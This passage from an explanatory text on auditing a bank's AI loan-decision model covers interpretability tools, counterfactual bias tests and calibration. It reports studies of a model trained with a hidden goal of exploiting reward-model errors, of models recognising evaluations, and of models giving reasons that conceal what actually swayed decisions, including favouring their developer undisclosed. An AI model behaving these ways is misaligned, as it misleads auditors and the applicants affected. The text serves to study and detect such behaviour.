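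Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then showed only a small part of the model's mechanisms. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) adds that understanding one graph takes a person a few hours, even for a prompt of only tens of words, which is far shorter than a loan file. At three hours each, a hundred prompts would take nearly two months of full-time work and explain perhaps 25 answers.

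Some failures come from leaving out attention. Ameisen and colleagues asked the model what year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" to features on the tokens of option B, but it didn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right answer. The same problem could easily arise in the loan case. A graph might connect "Refuse" to the line about missed payments without showing why the model gave that line so much attention.

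Error nodes, which nobody can interpret, are another problem. In the smaller test model, only about 61 percent of the influence on the output could be traced back to the prompt through features, and the rest started at error nodes. The graphs also omit inactive features by default, although the absence of a feature can decide an answer. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers questions about famous people because other features suppress the ones that lead it to decline.

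### Turning activations into sentences

Features and graphs need an expert to interpret them. In May 2026, Anthropic published a method that produces ordinary sentences instead. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model they want to study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives the activations at a single token and writes a few short paragraphs about them. The other, the reconstructor, receives only this text and tries to rebuild the activations. Training rewards both copies for reducing the error

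$$\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z) \rVert^2$$

where h is the original activations, z is the text and AR(z) is the reconstruction. The idea is that the text must contain real information about the activations, or the reconstructor couldn't rebuild them.

The reconstruction error does not require the explanation z to be readable. In early experiments, some runs began producing garbled text even as reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore first trained the verbalizer on another model's summaries of the text so far. Reconstruction then explained 30 to 40 percent of the variance, and further training raised this to between 60 and 80 percent. They also checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the explanations or translating them into French before reconstruction. This made little difference, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

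One of their cases resembles a real audit. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in another language. It gave a Russian answer to one prompt that mentioned vodka. The explanations referred to a Russian-speaking user before the word "vodka" had appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The researchers suspected faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

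The researchers also ran five tests where they could predict what the activations should contain. The explanations became more informative during training in all three models. Some gains were small, such as a rise from 83 to 86 percent in the score for Claude Opus 4.6 on a classification test.

A more demanding test used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that researchers had trained to have a hidden goal. The model had learned which features reward models, the systems that score answers during training, mistakenly rate highly, and it added those features to its answers, such as chocolate in every recipe. An automated auditor had to find the motive behind these habits without access to the training data that had created the goal. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the auditor succeeded less than 3 percent of the time without the new method, even when it had other interpretability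 tools, and still only 12 to 15 percent of the time with it.

The explanations may also reveal whether a model has recognised a test. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, the explanations referred to an evaluation in 26 percent of transcripts, compared with less than 1 percent of ordinary conversations. The model's written output rarely mentioned an evaluation. The researchers sampled 50 tokens per transcript and counted every transcript with at least one reference, so the percentages are only useful for comparison. An auditor who submits invented loan applications would want to know about such references, because a model that recognises a test may treat real applicants differently.

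Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the explanations contain a substantial rate of false statements, and that this rate did not fall during training. For example, when the model read a passage about Korean historical records, the explanation named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Statements about the general theme were more reliable than specific details, and statements that recurred at several tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers could check claims about the passage against its text, but no such check exists for claims about the model's reasoning. The verbalizer is itself a language model and could infer something plausible that the activations don't contain. The researchers recommend reading the explanations for themes and confirming any finding by another method.

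The explanations sometimes mention traits of the user, such as gender or occupation, that the text only implies. In a bias audit, this could alert the auditor to information she hadn't realised the bank's model was extracting. Like a probe, an explanation wouldn't show that the model used the information.

The method requires a lot of computation. Its main training stage took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors for the open model Gemma 3 27B. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each token it explains, so explaining every token of a 2,000-token loan application would produce about a million tokens of text.

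### Models built to be readable

Developers can train a model whose parts are easier to understand, instead of trying to decipher a finished one. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes language models in which training forces most parameters to zero. Each neuron then has few connections, so a researcher can follow them. On a set of simple tasks, the circuits, or groups of connected parts that perform a task, were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with similar prediction error. Removing the parts in a circuit severely damaged performance on its task, which is good evidence that the model relied on them.

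A later paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), tried to explain single parameters. It found explanations for a substantial fraction of the nonzero ones, a far larger fraction than in ordinary models. Parameters of zero need no explanation, so together with the explained ones they make up a large share of the network.

*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) limits the number of active neurons rather than the number of connections. Each layer of the model has 8,192 neurons, of which only eight can be active for a given token. A language model wrote a description of each sampled neuron and used it to predict which passages would activate the neuron. These predictions were right 87 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for an ordinary model that predicted text equally well (guessing would give 50 percent).

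They also traced why the model continued "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to" with "eat". Eleven neurons were enough to reproduce 95 percent of the probability the full model gave this word. One of them responded to hunger, and reversing it made "eat" much less likely and words such as "spin" more likely. In 14 of 15 further examples, a circuit of at most 50 neurons was enough to reach 95 percent.

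Because the neurons in this model are known, it can also be used to test the other methods. The researchers compared each neuron's output direction with the closest direction that a sparse autoencoder or a transcoder had found. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the sparse autoencoder averaged 0.47 and the transcoder 0.71. This supports Anthropic's choice of transcoders for circuit tracing, but even the better method recovered the true directions only roughly.

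Making a model this readable reduces its capability or requires more computing power. The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons per layer as the ordinary model to reach the same prediction error. It has only five layers and was trained on simple children's stories, so nobody knows whether the ratio would hold for a model that can assess a loan. Models with mostly zero parameters also take far more computing power to train than ordinary ones. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* suggests getting around this by training a small readable model alongside an existing ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them. For now, a bank cannot buy a readable model that performs as well as the leading ones.

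### What an auditor can learn from the inside

Suppose the bank's supplier gives the auditor the model's parameters, and she suspects that the place of worship counted against the applicant. She can train a probe to find where this information is present in the model just before it writes "Refuse". She can then suppress the corresponding direction while the model processes several hundred files and see whether the approval rate changes, using random directions of the same size as a control. If only the religious direction changes the rate, she has good evidence that the model can act on religion, including in files that never mention it outright. She couldn't learn this by deleting a line from the application.

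If she has no specific suspicion, sparse autoencoders and natural language autoencoders can suggest what to test. She could compare the features active in refused and approved files with similar finances, and look for any that should not affect a credit decision. Tools for this kind of work are available for open models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library for drawing attribution graphs, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their code and trained autoencoders for several open models. With a closed model, she would need the supplier to train such tools or let her do it.

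She cannot certify that the model ignores religion. Her probe may have missed information stored in another form, the relevant feature may have split into several, and error nodes may hide part of the computation that affects the recommendation. She also cannot give the applicant a complete account of how the model reached its recommendation, because the best available graphs show only a fraction of the computation, even for much shorter prompts. And if suppressing a direction changes the decision in one file, she still doesn't know how often this happens or which applicants it affects.

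## Testing decisions for bias

An auditor can find out how often a detail changes a model's decisions, and in whose favour, without looking inside the model. She changes only that detail in many applications and compares the model's decisions with those on the originals. People still disagree about what such results mean, partly because they use the word "bias" for different things.

### Three meanings of bias

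*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) uses "biased" in the broadest sense, to mean that changing some attribute of the input shifts a model's decisions more one way than the other. By this definition, a bank's model should be biased against high debt-to-income ratios. It may also be biased towards formal English, and the definition doesn't settle whether that is acceptable.

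In a narrower sense, bias means treating people differently because of a protected attribute, such as race, sex or religion. If replacing "church" with "mosque" in loan applications turns approvals into refusals, the model treats applicants differently because of their religion, although nobody told it to. US lawyers call this disparate treatment, but a court may want to know more than the test result before it finds that a lender broke the law.

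Disparate impact means that a neutral-looking practice harms one protected group more than others, whatever the intent. Suppose a model takes no account of where applicants were born but refuses anyone whose application contains several grammatical mistakes. If 20 percent of immigrants and 5 percent of other applicants make such mistakes, the practice hits immigrants four times as often. Changing the birthplace in a file would make no difference to the decision, so the auditor would miss the problem if that were her only test. She would have to compare outcomes for real groups of applicants, and then consider whether the practice serves a legitimate purpose. (The section on credit and banking covers how US lending law treats disparate impact.)

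### Why opacity makes bias harder to find

A language model contains no rule about religion that the auditor could look up. It also takes free text, so she has no fixed list of inputs to check. Deleting names and other obvious identifiers doesn't solve the problem, because other details act as proxies for them.

In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models can infer ethnicity and gender from proxies in CVs. They wrote 100 CVs for jobs in Singapore, leaving out names, then made 4,000 versions by adding languages, school activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of men and women from four ethnic groups. The models identified the ethnic group very accurately, with F1 scores above 0.92, mainly from the languages. The models identified gender nearly as well from the activities and hobbies.

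The additions also affected the results. Across 18 models, the versions typical of Chinese and Caucasian men tended to do best, and those typical of Malay and Indian candidates worst. An employer might reasonably value some of the added activities, such as a robotics club. But when Tan and colleagues changed only the stated language, the Chinese version still won most often in all four models they tested, even though none of the jobs required a particular language.

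Style can also act as a proxy. One example is dialect, which the section on courts and policing covers. An auditor who suspects religious bias will test for religion, but nothing in the model's output would lead her to test for casual phrasing.

### The counterfactual test

In a counterfactual test, the auditor runs the same case twice with one attribute changed and compares the decisions. Economists have long tested employers in this way, by sending out pairs of invented CVs under different names. For the bank's model, the procedure has five steps:

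1. Choose the attribute and the exact edit before seeing any results.
2. Make two versions of each application, using real files if possible.
3. Run both versions with the prompt, settings and model version that the bank actually uses.
4. Count the pairs in which the decision changed, separately for each direction.
5. Check whether chance could explain the imbalance, allowing for the number of attributes tested.

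Suppose the auditor takes 2,000 applications. In one version the applicant volunteers at a place of worship, and in the other at a community centre. She doesn't simply delete the line, because that would remove the evidence of volunteering as well as the religion. She gets these invented results:

| | Approved with community centre | Refused with community centre |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approved with place of worship | 1,150 | 50 |
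| Refused with place of worship | 90 | 710 |

The approval rate is 62 percent with the community centre and 60 percent with the place of worship, so the effect is 2 percentage points. Only the 140 pairs with different decisions tell her anything about the difference. If religion had no effect, some decisions might still change at random, but they should change about equally often in each direction, like 140 tosses of a fair coin. McNemar's test measures how far the split departs from that:

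$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(90-50)^2}{90+50} = \frac{40^2}{140} \approx 11.4$$

Here b and c are the numbers of changes in each direction. A fair coin would give a split at least this uneven about 7 times in 10,000, so p is about 0.0007. If the model were more erratic and the split were 540 to 500, the gap would still be 2 points, but the statistic would be only 1.5 and chance could easily explain the gap.

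The auditor probably tested other attributes too. At the usual threshold of 0.05, she should expect about two false alarms if she tests 40 attributes that have no effect. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/40 = 0.00125. Her result passes narrowly, since a split of 89 to 51 would have failed.

The test also assumes that the pairs are independent. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) made four pairs of candidates for each job advertisement, and the decisions on those four pairs may well resemble one another. They therefore repeated the analysis with each advertisement as a single observation, and the conclusions held.

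Failing to find an effect doesn't show that there is none. Even with the 2,000 pairs in this example, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.8 to 3.2 percentage points. With 200 pairs and the same proportions, the split would be 9 to 5, which could easily arise by chance.

### Letting a model propose the biases

The auditor still has to think of which attributes to test. Arcuschin and colleagues automated this step to search for unverbalized biases, meaning biases that affect a model's decisions but are not given as a justification in its reasoning. They tested seven models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on selecting candidates for interview, approving loans and admitting students to university.

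For each task, the researchers sorted the inputs into ten groups of similar texts and showed three from each group to a language model. Without seeing any of the decisions, this model proposed attributes that might sway a biased person. For each attribute, a model then wrote two versions of each input that differed in that attribute, and another model checked a sample of the pairs. Based on this check, the researchers removed 235 of the 556 attributes because the edits had changed too much else.

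The researchers started with about 200 inputs per attribute and doubled the number at each stage. They required much stronger evidence at the early stages and dropped attributes that had almost no chance of reaching significance, which saved about a third of the computation. An attribute made the final list if it passed McNemar's test after a Bonferroni correction and was cited in the reasoning in no more than 30 percent of the cases where the decision changed.

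Most of the listed effects were between 2 and 6 percentage points. These are some of the larger ones:

| Task | Version accepted more often | Model | Difference in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hiring | Woman | Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.1 |
| Hiring | Black candidate | QwQ-32B | 5.1 |
| Hiring | Speaks Spanish | QwQ-32B | 4.0 |
| Loans | Ethnic minority | Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.0 |
| Loans | Flawless English | Gemma 3 27B | 4.8 |
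| Loans | Formal tone | Gemma 3 27B | 4.4 |
| Admissions | Woman | QwQ-32B | 6.0 |
| Admissions | Minority-sounding name | Gemma 3 12B | 5.8 |

In six of the models, all 22 gender effects on the list favoured women, and all 21 effects of race, ethnicity or religion favoured minorities. These 43 effects are not independent, because the procedure often tested one attribute with several edits. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that training against discrimination may have overcorrected, but they have no direct evidence for this.

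One of the effects appeared across 2,500 loan applications, where Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants from the majority religion. It cited religion in its reasoning in only 12.4 percent of the cases where changing the applicant's religion changed the decision. In one pair of applications that differed only in a sentence about religion, its explanation for refusing one was that the debt-to-income ratio was a decisive problem, while its explanation for approving the other was that good credit outweighed the same ratio. A loan officer who read only one of these explanations would have had no reason to doubt it.

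The auditor in an earlier section started with a 20 percent suspicion that religion had affected a decision. If the model's reasoning mentioned such an influence 12.4 percent of the time, finding no mention of religion would lower her suspicion only to 18 percent. The 12.4 percent rate is low partly because the list contains only factors that the reasoning seldom mentions, but she can't know in advance whether her case involves such a factor.

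The models' reasoning cited many other factors, some with much larger effects. In a follow-up test on hiring, good English raised acceptance by 21.5 points, and 79 percent of the responses cited it. Living near the job made a 20-point difference in one of the tests, and the reasoning always cited it. A model's unverbalized biases are therefore not necessarily its largest or most harmful.

A model with few unverbalized biases does not necessarily make fairer decisions. Grok 4.1 Fast had none in admissions because its reasoning mentioned demographic details so often. It mentioned one attribute related to race in 67.5 percent of ordinary responses, compared with 6 percent for GPT-4.1. In loan decisions, it sometimes noted such details and called them irrelevant. The definition counts even this as citing the factor, so if a model used religion while denying it, that bias could go uncounted.

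In the one direct comparison, a model trained to reason was no better at disclosing its biases than a standard model. QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct come from the same base model, but only QwQ-32B had reinforcement learning to reason. On loans, each had three unverbalized biases, and the filter removed about 97 percent of each model's significant factors because its reasoning cited them. QwQ-32B had a gender bias that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct lacked, while Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had a bias towards formal writing. Reasoning models have been considerably better than standard ones at acknowledging planted hints, but that advantage may not carry over to biases that training produced, although this comparison covered only one pair of models on one task.

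To check the procedure, the researchers instructed a model to apply biases they had chosen. The procedure found 34 of 40 secret biases and correctly left all 40 openly stated ones off the list. It was less consistent at finding biases the model already had. In five runs on the same model and task, it found a gender bias every time but a bias towards ethnic minorities only twice. A single run can miss biases, so an auditor who gets a short list should run the procedure again.

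Undisclosed factors also influence newer models, and these needn't involve the person being judged. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein et al., 2026) asked models how likely the AI bubble was to burst and mentioned a possible investment. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability when the investment was in Anthropic, its developer, than when it was in OpenAI, and mostly didn't disclose the influence. Few auditors of a bank's model would think to test whether it favours applicants who work for the company that developed the model.

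### Bias that appears in realistic prompts

A model can pass a counterfactual test and still be biased in use if the test prompt is simpler than the real one. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, began with a plain hiring prompt that told the model not to discriminate, using four versions of that instruction. On average, the four open models they tested showed racial gaps of less than 2 points.

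They then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details in the prompt, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points, in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking these commercial models to reason before deciding removed the gap, but telling them to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates brought it back. (For that last test, the researchers replaced Claude 4 Sonnet with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because the newer model rejected nearly everyone.)

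Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. The phrases about diversity in Meta's description seemed a likely cause, but deleting them made little difference.

The researchers also removed the names and added membership of a college's alumni network. Models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges Howard and Morehouse over those from Georgetown and Emory. A search of the models' reasoning found no mention of race or gender in any of the biased conditions. This included the reasoning on 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet, reasoning at length, changed its decision when the demographic details changed.

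The instructions failed in these tests, and they may have side effects even when they help. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) found that telling models to ignore race and gender reduced the bias only partly. The instruction also made their answers less like the ones they gave when the prompt omitted that information. If the bank wants decisions without knowledge of religion, it should remove the information where it can, rather than ask the model to ignore it.

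### Removing the attribute from the activations

Since proxies make it impossible to remove everything from the text, Karvonen and Marks tried removing race and gender from the activations instead. They ran each open model on invented scenarios about Black and White people and averaged the activations at each layer. The difference between the two averages, scaled by how much each activation usually varies, gave them a direction u of length one. They did the same for men and women. During a hiring decision they changed each vector of activations v to

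$$v' = v - (v \cdot u - b)\,u$$

where b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages along u. If the averages are 3 and 1, then b is 2. A CV that scores 2.8 along the direction and one that scores 1.1 both end up at 2, so later layers can no longer tell them apart by that number.

This reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every setting, and typically to below 1. Scores on a broad knowledge test fell by between 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B and 3.7 for Gemma 3 12B. The edit also reduced the bias linked to college names, although the researchers had derived the directions from separate texts unrelated to colleges. This is good evidence that the models were inferring race from the colleges rather than simply rating some colleges higher, a possibility the behavioural test alone could not rule out.

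The method requires white-box access, so a bank that rents its model would need the supplier to apply it. It may also have more side effects when used on other attributes. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025) removed sparse autoencoder features linked to race, gender and education. Removing race features reduced bias for technical jobs but could increase it for manual ones, and some edits aimed at education reduced gender bias but increased race bias. An auditor should therefore repeat all her tests after such an edit, including those the model passed before.

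Even a perfect edit would address only different treatment. The model that refuses applications with grammatical mistakes would still refuse them if it had no information about where the applicants were born, so its disparate impact would remain.

### Does the bias always run the same way?

Like the results so far, a larger test by Gao and colleagues suggests that current models often favour women and minorities, though not every model does. The researchers gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of invented candidates with typically Black or White names and asked for a one-word decision on whether to call each candidate. GPT-3.5, from 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 points. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names, and several favoured Black names, by as much as 3 points. Most also favoured women. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or gender.

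But the direction of the bias can change with the question. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five mostly older models to estimate salaries for 2,484 CVs, each in versions for men and women from six ethnic groups. On average, every model's estimates were 1 to 3 percent higher for the male versions, whether the prompt described an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert with fairness training. A company that used one model to select candidates and another to suggest their pay could therefore favour women at one step and men at the next. Tan and colleagues found that Chinese and Caucasian men were favoured in Singapore.

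Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, ran ten published or purpose-built bias tests on the same ten leading models. Eight tests detected gender bias. On the other two, the models nearly always chose a neutral answer such as "unknown". The eight tests' rankings of the most biased models agreed no better than chance, with an agreement score of 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. When forced to choose between equal candidates, the models mostly favoured women, but their free writing followed the usual stereotypes.

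A supplier's claim that its model did best on a fairness benchmark is thus weak evidence about the bank's loan decisions. The auditor needs to test the decision the bank makes, using the bank's own prompt. She should also use realistic files, because models may respond differently when they detect a test. *FairFund-Bench* (2026) gives such behavior as one reason earlier audits contradict one another, sometimes about the same model.

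### Edits that change too much

A counterfactual test depends on the quality of its edits. In the religion example from Arcuschin and colleagues, the automatic editor had made a man called Miguel Garcia a Hindu. That combination of name and religion is unusual enough that the model may have reacted to it rather than to the religion alone.

Editing a request to test for bias can also change other facts relevant to the decision. In one example, a formal and a casual request both ask for a loan to pay for a holiday. The formal one describes a much-needed trip with the family, and the casual one describes relaxing and having a great time. Gemma 3 27B approved the formal request and refused the casual one, but the mention of family might also have influenced a human loan officer.

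Keita and colleagues measured how much this can matter. The male and female versions of their CVs differed in name, title and pronouns, but also in descriptive words, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. For 300 CVs, they varied the descriptive words separately from the name, title and pronouns. The descriptive words alone raised the salary estimate in all eight combinations of model and recruiter they tested. The name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect in only four, where they accounted for between about a third and three fifths of the gap. The original comparison had therefore measured the effects of gender and wording together.

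Some attributes are hard to edit without changing others. To make a candidate seem older, the automatic editor added jobs from twenty years earlier, which also made the candidate more experienced. The quality check rejected every sampled pair, so the procedure couldn't test for bias based on age inferred from work history. An auditor could state the age in the CV instead, but few real CVs include it.

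### Combined attributes and small effects

Testing one attribute at a time can hide a bias that depends on a combination of them. Suppose a model approves women from one ethnic group 4 percentage points less often than men, and women from another group of the same size 4 percentage points more often. The average effect of gender is then zero. In the Singapore study, when models compared CVs directly, the male versions did better among Chinese and Caucasian candidates, but the female versions did better among Malay and Indian ones.

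Testing every combination of attributes quickly makes the significance threshold stricter. Forty attributes form 780 pairs, which lowers the corrected threshold from 0.00125 to about 0.00006. An auditor will usually do better to choose a few combinations in advance, based on who applies to the bank and who has complained.

If the bank decides 50,000 applications a year that mention a place of worship, a gap of 2 percentage points means it will refuse about 1,000 more of them than if they mentioned a community centre. This average gap also understates how many decisions depend on the detail. In the worked example, 4.5 percent of applicants would lose their loan by mentioning a place of worship and 2.5 percent would gain one, although some of these changes will be random.

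The auditor can estimate the effect on the woman in the loan case by running both versions of her file many times. If the model approves her in 27 of 100 runs with the place of worship and 45 of 100 with the community centre, the mention of the place of worship probably lowered her chance of approval, whatever the average effect across other applicants.

### Does testing make explanation unnecessary?

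To find out whether mentioning a place of worship shifts the bank's decisions, the auditor would do better to run a counterfactual test than to rely on any explanation. The test requires only black-box access, it doesn't depend on the model's explanation of itself, and other people can repeat it. A court or regulator could reasonably accept the results as evidence without anyone understanding the model's parameters.

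However, the result applies only to the attributes, prompts and model version she tested. Karvonen and Marks made an apparently fair model biased by adding a company description to the prompt, and the bank may change its own prompt next month. The model's stated reasons or a surprising attribution score could also lead her to another attribute to test.

A test also doesn't show why the decisions shift, and the right fix depends on the cause. If the model infers religion from the volunteering and reacts to the religion, editing the activations might help. If it simply treats paid work as more reliable than volunteering, that edit wouldn't address the cause. The applicant still needs reasons too, and learning that religion made no difference would rule out one explanation but wouldn't tell her why she was refused.

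## Measuring reliability and finding the limits of use

Besides testing for bias, the bank needs to know how often its model is wrong across all applicants. Nobody understands language models well enough to calculate which loan applications one will get wrong, so the bank has to run the model on a sample and count the errors. It must first decide what counts as an error. For a recommendation, this might be any case where two experienced loan officers, working separately, both reach the opposite conclusion from the model's.

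### What a sample can show

Suppose the auditor runs 3,000 independent applications and finds no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. With 95 percent confidence, she can rule out any rate that would make this chance smaller than 5 percent. For a sample of n cases, the limit is given by

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

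which is about 0.1 percent for 3,000 cases. A model at that limit would still make 1,000 errors in a million decisions. A single error in the sample would raise the limit to about 0.16 percent. To bring it down to one in a million, she would need three million cases without an error.

The calculation fails if the cases aren't independent. If she makes 3,000 files by changing the names and amounts in 100 real ones, she may learn little more than she would from the original 100.

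The result also holds only if future cases resemble the tested ones. If only 30 of the 3,000 applicants are seasonal workers, finding no errors is compatible with an error rate of almost 10 percent among them. To lower that limit to 1 percent, she would need about 300 seasonal workers, so she would have to pick them deliberately. High scores on general tests are even weaker evidence. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that rank highest on its own capabilities index.

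### Looking for the edge of competence

An ordinary sample contains few cases near the limit of what the model can do, so the auditor has to find or create them. She can start with files the model handled correctly.

| What the auditor does | What a reliable model does |
| --- | --- |
| Runs the same file ten times | Gives the same recommendation each time |
| Rewords the request or the applicant's statement | Gives the same recommendation |
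| Adds an irrelevant detail, such as a favourite sport | Gives the same recommendation |
| Selects files from small groups, such as seasonal workers | Makes errors about as rarely as elsewhere |
| Deletes a necessary fact, such as the income | Asks for the fact instead of recommending |

Repeated runs can distinguish between two situations that produce the same average accuracy. A model with 97 percent accuracy might always fail on the same 3 percent of files, or it might have a 3 percent chance of failing on any file. In the second case, its chance of getting a given file right four times in a row would be only 89 percent.

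*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of inconsistency with 544 questions that people find easy, arranged in families of four close variants. The best five of 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, but averaged 86 percent when they had to be right across repeated tries and variants. All five succeeded at least once in every family, so they had the ability but were not reliable. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of all wrong answers, which matters to a bank that feeds its model scanned payslips. The error rates probably overstate the problem for simple questions in general, because the researchers built each family from a question that at least one model had already got wrong.

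Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps. They ran each task five times and scored consistency as

$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2p_t-1)^2$$

where T is the number of tasks and p_t is the share of runs in which the agent completed task t. Five successes score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, which is reasonable when the aim is to find the limits of use. A bank can send a kind of application that the model always gets wrong to a person, but it can't do that with errors that occur at random.

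Consistency was low for all 15 models, the newest of which came out in mid-2026. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models performed well when a tool failed or returned data in a different format, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions.

The answer key needs checking too. Rabanser and colleagues used two tests. One originally had 50 tasks, but other researchers had found errors in 24 of them. Without those tasks, the models looked better calibrated, because errors in the key had caused some confident, correct answers to be marked wrong.

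A model can make errors that are easy to overlook when its input leaves out a relevant fact. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. When rules differed among the four nations of the UK, several chatbots gave one answer as if it applied to all four. Similarly, a bank's model might assume that a stated income is before tax when the file doesn't show whether it is.

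After these tests, the bank can write down the limits of use. For example, it might use the model only for salaried applicants with typed documents and no missing facts, and send all other files to a loan officer.

### Stated confidence and actual accuracy

The bank could also ask the model how confident it is and have people check the doubtful cases. This works only if the model's confidence matches its accuracy. A model is calibrated if, among the answers to which it assigns 80 percent confidence, about 80 percent are correct. In an invented example, the auditor compares 1,000 recommendations with the loan officers' verdicts:

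| Stated confidence | Number of recommendations | Share correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 200 | 62% |
| 80% | 300 | 76% |
| 95% | 500 | 85% |

The gaps are 2, 4 and 10 percentage points. Their average, weighted by the number of recommendations, is 6.6 points and is called the expected calibration error. If the bank accepted the third group's recommendations without checking them, it would expect 25 errors and get 75.

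Calibration isn't enough on its own. This model is right about 78 percent of the time, so it would be almost perfectly calibrated if it stated 78 percent for every file, but nobody could then tell which files to check. The Brier score penalises both poor calibration and failure to separate right answers from wrong ones. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better. Someone who guesses at random among four options and states 25 percent each time scores 0.1875 on average.

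ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models. The questions included ones that nobody could answer without special knowledge, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, close to the 0.105 of a person with internet access and a minute per question. Five models scored worse than the honest guesser. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, was also one of the newest, so an update can make a model's confidence less trustworthy.

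Overconfidence tends to be worst on hard questions. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 models from 2024 and 2025 were on average 88 percent confident and 79 percent correct. In one test, models guessed a person's age at death from their sex and current age, and stated their confidence that the guess was within a given number of years. The true probability can be calculated from official life tables. When the guess had to be within one year, the models' average confidence was 34 percent, while the true probability was under 10 percent. On easy questions they were often underconfident. Reasoning models did much better than the others on this test, with an average confidence of 53.5 percent and a score of 54.2 percent.

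Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models. But on one of their two tests, the newest models had not improved at giving their successes higher confidence than their failures, and some were worse. A bank that wants to check only the doubtful files needs that ability most.

A model's activations may indicate its accuracy better than its stated confidence does. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that activations contain a well-calibrated signal of whether an answer is correct, and that the direction encoding this signal is almost unrelated to the one for stated confidence. Adjusting the stated confidence to match the signal reduced calibration error by a factor of four to seven, but this adjustment requires white-box access. With only black-box access, the auditor can run each file several times and treat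 differing answers as a sign of doubt, though this won't catch errors that the model makes every time.

### Why models state falsehoods

A confident false statement is often called a hallucination. For example, the bank's model might cite a third missed payment when the file lists two. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces part of the problem to the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out the ones it hasn't learned. The mathematician Alan Turing showed that the share of items appearing exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. The paper uses this idea to prove that if 20 percent of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong after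 this stage. The proof assumes that the model is calibrated, which this stage tends to ensure.

Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but the usual tests discourage this. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine marked answers simply right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". Under such a rule, guessing is always at least as good as abstaining. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each error. With a probability p of being right, the expected score from answering is

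$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only if p is greater than t. At a threshold of 90 percent, an error costs nine points. A bank could score its own tests this way, with a penalty that reflects what a wrong recommendation costs.

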